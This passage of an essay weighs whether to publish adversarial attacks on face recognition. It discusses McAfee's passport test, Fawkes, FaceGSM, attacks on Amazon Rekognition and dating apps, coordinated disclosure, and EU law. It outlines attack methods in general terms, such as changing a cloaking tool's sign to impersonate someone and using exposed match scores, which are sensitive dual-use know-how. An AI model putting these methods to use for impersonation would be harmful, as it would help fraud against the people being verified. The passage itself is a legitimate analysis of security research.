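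Raj Samani, the team's chief scientist, defended publication in an interview for Information Age's *face scanners can be tricked*, saying that "by being open and transparent about the vulnerabilities, we can explore these limitations". McAfee published the finding, an outline of the method and videos. The write-up includes no code and doesn't mention warning vendors in advance, though Chick hopes to work with them on better designs. McAfee also had a commercial reason to publicise the work, which it was about to present at Black Hat, a large security conference.

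The photo-cloaking program Fawkes had come out two weeks earlier. jake (2020) announced it on the Linux news site LWN in *Image "Cloaking" for Personal Privacy* and noted its BSD licence, which lets people use and change the code for almost any purpose. Shan and colleagues released it because they saw no practical protection against companies such as Clearview AI. Users didn't need to know anything about machine learning. According to DIYPhotography's *This Free App Protects Your Face From Facial Recognition* (2026), the program is still available, with caveats about its age.

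A private warning to the companies scraping photos would have defeated the purpose of Fawkes, which was designed to work against them. Publishing it alerted them anyway, and anyone who can run the program can use its output to train a model that recognizes faces despite the cloaks, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did.

*FaceGSM* (2026), from BINUS University in Indonesia, presents a program that the university recommends for teaching security. The program uses the basic gradient attack for impersonation. It supports several well-known models, including FaceNet, ArcFace and GhostFaceNet, and accepts stored photos, new camera photos and live video.

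BINUS University argues that a weakness found in all of these models comes from their shared approach rather than from any one architecture. RobFR's results support this, but the description of FaceGSM gives no success rates or match thresholds. FaceGSM computes a separate attack for each model, so its support for several models doesn't show that a picture made for one would fool another.

FaceGSM's description also makes its live video feature sound more dangerous than it is. The attack changes the digital frames, not the person's face, so an impostor using it against a bank's app would still need a way to inject the altered video, and the description doesn't include one.

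| Release | Stated purpose | What people could get | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee's passport test | Improve automated identity checks | Finding, outline of the method, videos | Specialists able to rebuild the system |
| Fawkes | Protect photos from scraping | Paper, code, finished program | Anyone with a computer |
| FaceGSM | Teach students about attacks and defences | Code, user guide, finished program | People comfortable with command-line software |

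FaceGSM adds the least to what is known about face recognition, since its gradient method is more than ten years old, but it reduces the skill needed to try an attack. McAfee claimed a new finding, but readers had to rebuild the software themselves. Counting papers is therefore a poor way to judge how much a release helps an attacker.

### Why advance warning fits public models badly

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, and they agree on a publication date that gives the maker time to prepare a fix. Researchers often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, so that a slow maker can't keep the flaw secret indefinitely.

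Delaying publication of an attack helps if someone can use the time to fix the flaw. If a company needs 60 days to fix its app, waiting that long to publish spares its users attacks in the meantime by people who would have learned the method from the paper. If the company can't fix the flaw, the delay only postpones those attacks and leaves customers unaware of the problem for 60 days.

The first difficulty with a public model is finding out whom to warn. InsightFace may know which companies bought commercial rights to its weights, but not who uses the millions of free downloads. A developer may have put the weights into a product years ago without telling anyone, and another may have copied them from that product.

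The maker also can't take back a downloaded file. InsightFace could remove a model from its list, but existing copies would keep working. A public announcement is the only way to reach the people who have those copies, and it would reach attackers too.

The third difficulty is that there may be no good replacement. Sunpill Kim and colleagues tried their score-based attack on four adversarially trained models from RobFR at an FMR of 0.1%. The attack never succeeded on LFW, but the models accepted only 13% to 52% of genuine pairs, which would make them useless for most logins. They also tested a model with a mathematical guarantee against small pixel changes. It accepted 84% of genuine pairs, but the attack succeeded 76% to 91% of the time because it generates a new face instead of slightly altering an existing image.

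Advance warning makes more sense for some other findings about public models and the services attacked with their help.

| Finding | Who can act | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| A model file can run hidden code | The toolkit's maker | Issue an update |
| Somebody has uploaded a model with a backdoor | The website that hosts it | Remove the file and publish a warning |
| An app shows match scores to strangers | The app's developer | Hide the scores |
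| A demonstration has a loose default threshold | The project's developers | Change the default |
| Small pixel changes fool the weights | Developers of each product | Add checks around the matcher or replace it |

A commercial service can also respond faster than the maker of a public model because it controls the running copy and doesn't have to wait for customers to install an update. Amazon, for example, announced a new version of its face model in December 2023. Changjin Kim and colleagues tested that version with a 2024 attack, which they had built on to develop their own. The 2024 attack succeeded on LFW in 21.1% of cases at Amazon's default threshold, down from the 27.0% first reported. They suspect the new model explains the difference. The update didn't solve the problem, since their improved attack almost always succeeded at the same threshold.

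### What researchers report about warning vendors

Tang and colleagues told SenseTime about their attack in 2018. The newer work on commercial services is less clear about whether the researchers warned the companies, although a warning could help most in these cases.

Changjin Kim and colleagues write in the ethical statement of their 2026 paper that their goal is to understand weaknesses, "not to facilitate misuse". They tested in a controlled setting and attacked no real deployments. They don't mention telling Amazon anywhere in the main text. Amazon could have considered restricting access to scores or warning customers not to expose them.

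Cost wouldn't deter many attackers. The researchers put the fees at about 20 US cents for the first victim and 10 cents for each later one, not counting storage for faces on Amazon's servers. An attacker would still need a way to get scores against the victim's stored template.

In the 2025 study, Sunpill Kim and colleagues went further by putting false profile pictures on live dating apps. They used their own faces, so they didn't impersonate anybody else, but other users who hadn't agreed to take part could have come across the verified profiles. In the main text of the July 2025 version, they don't mention warning Amazon or the apps' operators, but they promise to release the source code once a conference accepts the paper. They presented the work at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, later that year.

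Adversa AI, a security company, claims to follow responsible disclosure, an older name for much the same practice. It used several face recognition models to develop altered photos meant to fool PimEyes, a face search engine. The company says it is coordinating with organisations to protect their systems, though its statement doesn't name them. PimEyes is easy to contact, but photos designed to transfer between models may also work on services that the company hasn't thought to warn.

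Some researchers treat publishing attacks as the way to improve security. Huang et al. introduce AdvFaceGAN as an attempt to reveal weaknesses in commercial systems and so advance security. A published paper can do both, but a vendor who reads it on the same day as an attacker has no time to fix the weakness before the attacker learns of it.

Organised contests avoid part of the problem. In the 2025 contest that Tremoço and colleagues ran, teams submitted their own systems for attack, so they had all agreed to be tested. But a contest can't reveal much about the systems of companies that don't enter.

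### The protester and the impostor

Albert, Penney, Schneier and Kumar (2020) argue in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* that attacks can serve socially desirable ends, and that defences can help suppress dissent or prevent people from investigating a system. They question the assumption, built into the usual rules of disclosure, that the maker and the public have the same interests. For example, if a researcher privately tells a surveillance company how protesters avoid its cameras, the company can fix the flaw before the protesters learn that their method worked.

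A program that lowers a photo's similarity score to a person's own template can raise its score to someone else's if a programmer changes the sign and the template. Fawkes already moves photos towards another person's embeddings to confuse a scraper. Someone with the open code could instead choose a target whose account they want to open.

In FaceSec, however, attackers who knew nothing about the model could sometimes dodge recognition with digitally added accessories but almost never managed to impersonate someone. Publishing such a pattern therefore helps people avoid recognition more than it helps impostors. It can still do harm, because a fugitive on a watch list also benefits from dodging. Researchers should report success rates for dodging and impersonation separately, because a study that helps a protester avoid recognition can be nearly useless to a thief who needs to pass as someone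 else.

A public tool can also give false confidence to the people it is meant to help, such as the activists who approached Albert and colleagues. A protester who relies on a pattern could be arrested if it fails, while a student who tries FaceGSM on a laptop loses nothing. Anyone who releases a tool for protesters therefore needs to test it on a much wider range of people and publish how often it fails.

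BINUS University gives its students a simpler rule. It classes work on a person's own images, models and datasets as research, and using the technique against a system that verifies real identities as fraud. It adds that the technique and "the authorization to use it are separate things". This is good advice for a classroom, but it leaves out professional testers whom a bank hires to attack its login. Most research in this field would also fail the first condition, because it uses photos from collections such as LFW, which contain other people's pictures from the web.

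### How much should researchers publish?

Supporters of full publication can cite mistakes that other researchers found only because the material had been released. Terhörst and colleagues corrected an alarming claim by showing that published master faces barely worked on six newer matchers. Parlayıcı and colleagues read released code and found that several methods skipped face alignment, which corrected a reassuring claim. Sunpill Kim and colleagues could test their attack against adversarial training because RobFR's trained models were public.

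A critic could reply that only a few specialists needed access for those checks. Publication also saves attackers work. Changjin Kim and colleagues converted Amazon's confidence scores into similarities using values from the published code of the 2024 attack, instead of working them out again. One of the colleagues, Jae Hong Seo, had also worked on that attack and could probably have obtained the values without publication, but strangers can now reuse them too.

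Staged release is meant to give defenders time to respond before attack code is widely available. Researchers could first warn the affected services, then publish the results and general method, and release working code later or only to other researchers. This suits the attack on Rekognition because Amazon and its customers can act on a warning, but the code's release date has to depend on their progress. The 2025 promise to release code on acceptance tied the date to peer review rather than to whether any dating app had changed its checks.

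The best objection to staging is that a good description of an attack may be enough to reproduce it. A skilled programmer can write a gradient attack from a few lines of mathematics, so holding back the code mainly stops beginners. Access by application also favours university researchers over activists and small companies, who may have more urgent reasons to test a system. Staging is probably more useful for attacks like McAfee's, which require a carefully trained generator, than for the simple method in FaceGSM.

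The case for withholding an attack is strongest when it works on a particular system that nobody can fix soon. Publishing would then give attackers a method that keeps working, while users could do little except stop using the system. But withholding the attack also leaves customers unaware of the risk. A company that followed Amazon's advice and set a threshold of 99 might reasonably have thought it could show match scores safely, and Changjin Kim and colleagues' result gives it a reason to hide them.

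Paik and colleagues urge more caution about revealing which face recognition service a company relies on, because the impostor in their master face attack pays at most $100 for access to the same commercial service that the target uses. Secrecy wouldn't add much to the cost, since an attacker could prepare master faces for several services for a few hundred dollars. It could still reduce the success rate, because an attacker with five login attempts would have to divide them among the possible services. But it would also make it harder for customers and outside researchers to learn whose software checks customers' faces.

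On balance, delaying publication does little good when every public model shares the weakness and researchers have known about it for years. Publishing full results, including failures, helps buyers more than it helps impostors. Working code or finished attack images for a named service deserve more caution, because they save an attacker effort and the service can use advance notice to prepare.

### Does publication lead to fraud?

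Evidence that criminals use published attacks would help settle this debate. Samani told Information Age in 2020 that the passport attack was "not something we have actively seen being exploited". That was one company's observation when it announced the attack, so it doesn't cover what happened after publication. Chick and BINUS University also give no example of fraud that used their methods. These accounts neither establish nor rule out a link between publication and fraud.

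A link between published attacks and later misuse would be hard to detect. A successful impersonation looks like an ordinary login in a company's records, and successful dodging looks like an ordinary failure to match. Investigators who recovered an altered photo might still be unable to tell which program made it. More convincing evidence would be a photo from a fraud case with the distinctive pattern of a published tool, or a jump in attempts shortly after a release. Finding either would require companies to keep and share the submitted images.

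Without such evidence, the risk of publishing an attack can be judged by whether criminals already have an easier method. Against a login without liveness detection, a good printed photo of the victim already works nearly every time, so a pixel attack adds little. The dating app attack adds more. Sunpill Kim and colleagues warn that romance scammers could use it, and the concern is plausible because a scammer wants a profile picture that looks like someone else but still passes a live check of the scammer's own face. A stolen photo would normally fail that check.

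### Duties under European law

European law puts duties mainly on companies that sell or supply products, and far fewer on people who publish attacks. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to make a model err. These categories include the backdoors and altered photos studied in research on public models.

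The article sets no maximum attack success rate. It calls for the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. In 2020, Chick had similarly called for a formal standard for how reliable a machine learning system is under attack.

These duties don't apply yet. The act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses that the act lists as high-risk, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

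Many of the systems discussed here may never come under Article 15. The act's list of high-risk biometric uses leaves out systems whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. A police system that searches a crowd for suspects is on the list, but a phone login or a bank's selfie check generally isn't. Most impersonation research concerns this second kind of system.

The Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, covers a wider range of products, including most commercially supplied software. Article 14 requires manufacturers to report a vulnerability once they learn that attackers are actively exploiting it. They must send a national security response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The act set this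 duty to start on 11 September 2026 and most of its other requirements to start on 11 December 2027.

The act's reporting duty requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability without the system owner's permission, so a research paper alone doesn't trigger it. Nobody has to file a report within 24 hours because researchers fooled their own copy of InsightFace, but a lock maker probably does if it learns that burglars have used the same attack on its locks.

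From December 2027, manufacturers must also supply products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Under the act, a vulnerability is exploitable only if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions", so not every weakness that researchers demonstrate on a laptop will count. For example, a picture that fools a matcher might not count if liveness detection reliably blocks it. Tests of complete products will therefore matter more under this rule than tests of the weights alone.

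The act covers open-source software only when somebody supplies it as part of a commercial activity. A hobbyist who gives away a model and its code would normally have no duties under it. Organisations that provide lasting support for open-source software meant for commercial use have lighter duties. They must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with authorities, but they don't face the act's fines.

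InsightFace fits these categories poorly. The research-only terms on its free weights don't meet the act's definition of open source, and its sale of commercial rights looks like commercial activity. A file of weights sold separately also may not count as software, because the act defines software as computer code. This doubt doesn't apply to a finished product that contains the weights.

The developer of that product will have to check third-party components with due care, including free ones. Developers who find a vulnerability in a component must tell its maintainer and deal with it in their own product. They must also have a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for reports. This should make it easier for researchers to reach companies that use public models, if they know which companies those are.

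Neither act requires an independent researcher to warn anyone before publishing, but the Cyber Resilience Act lets anyone voluntarily report a vulnerability to a national response team or ENISA. A researcher who does not know who uses a public model commercially could report a finding this way, but the authorities may not know either.
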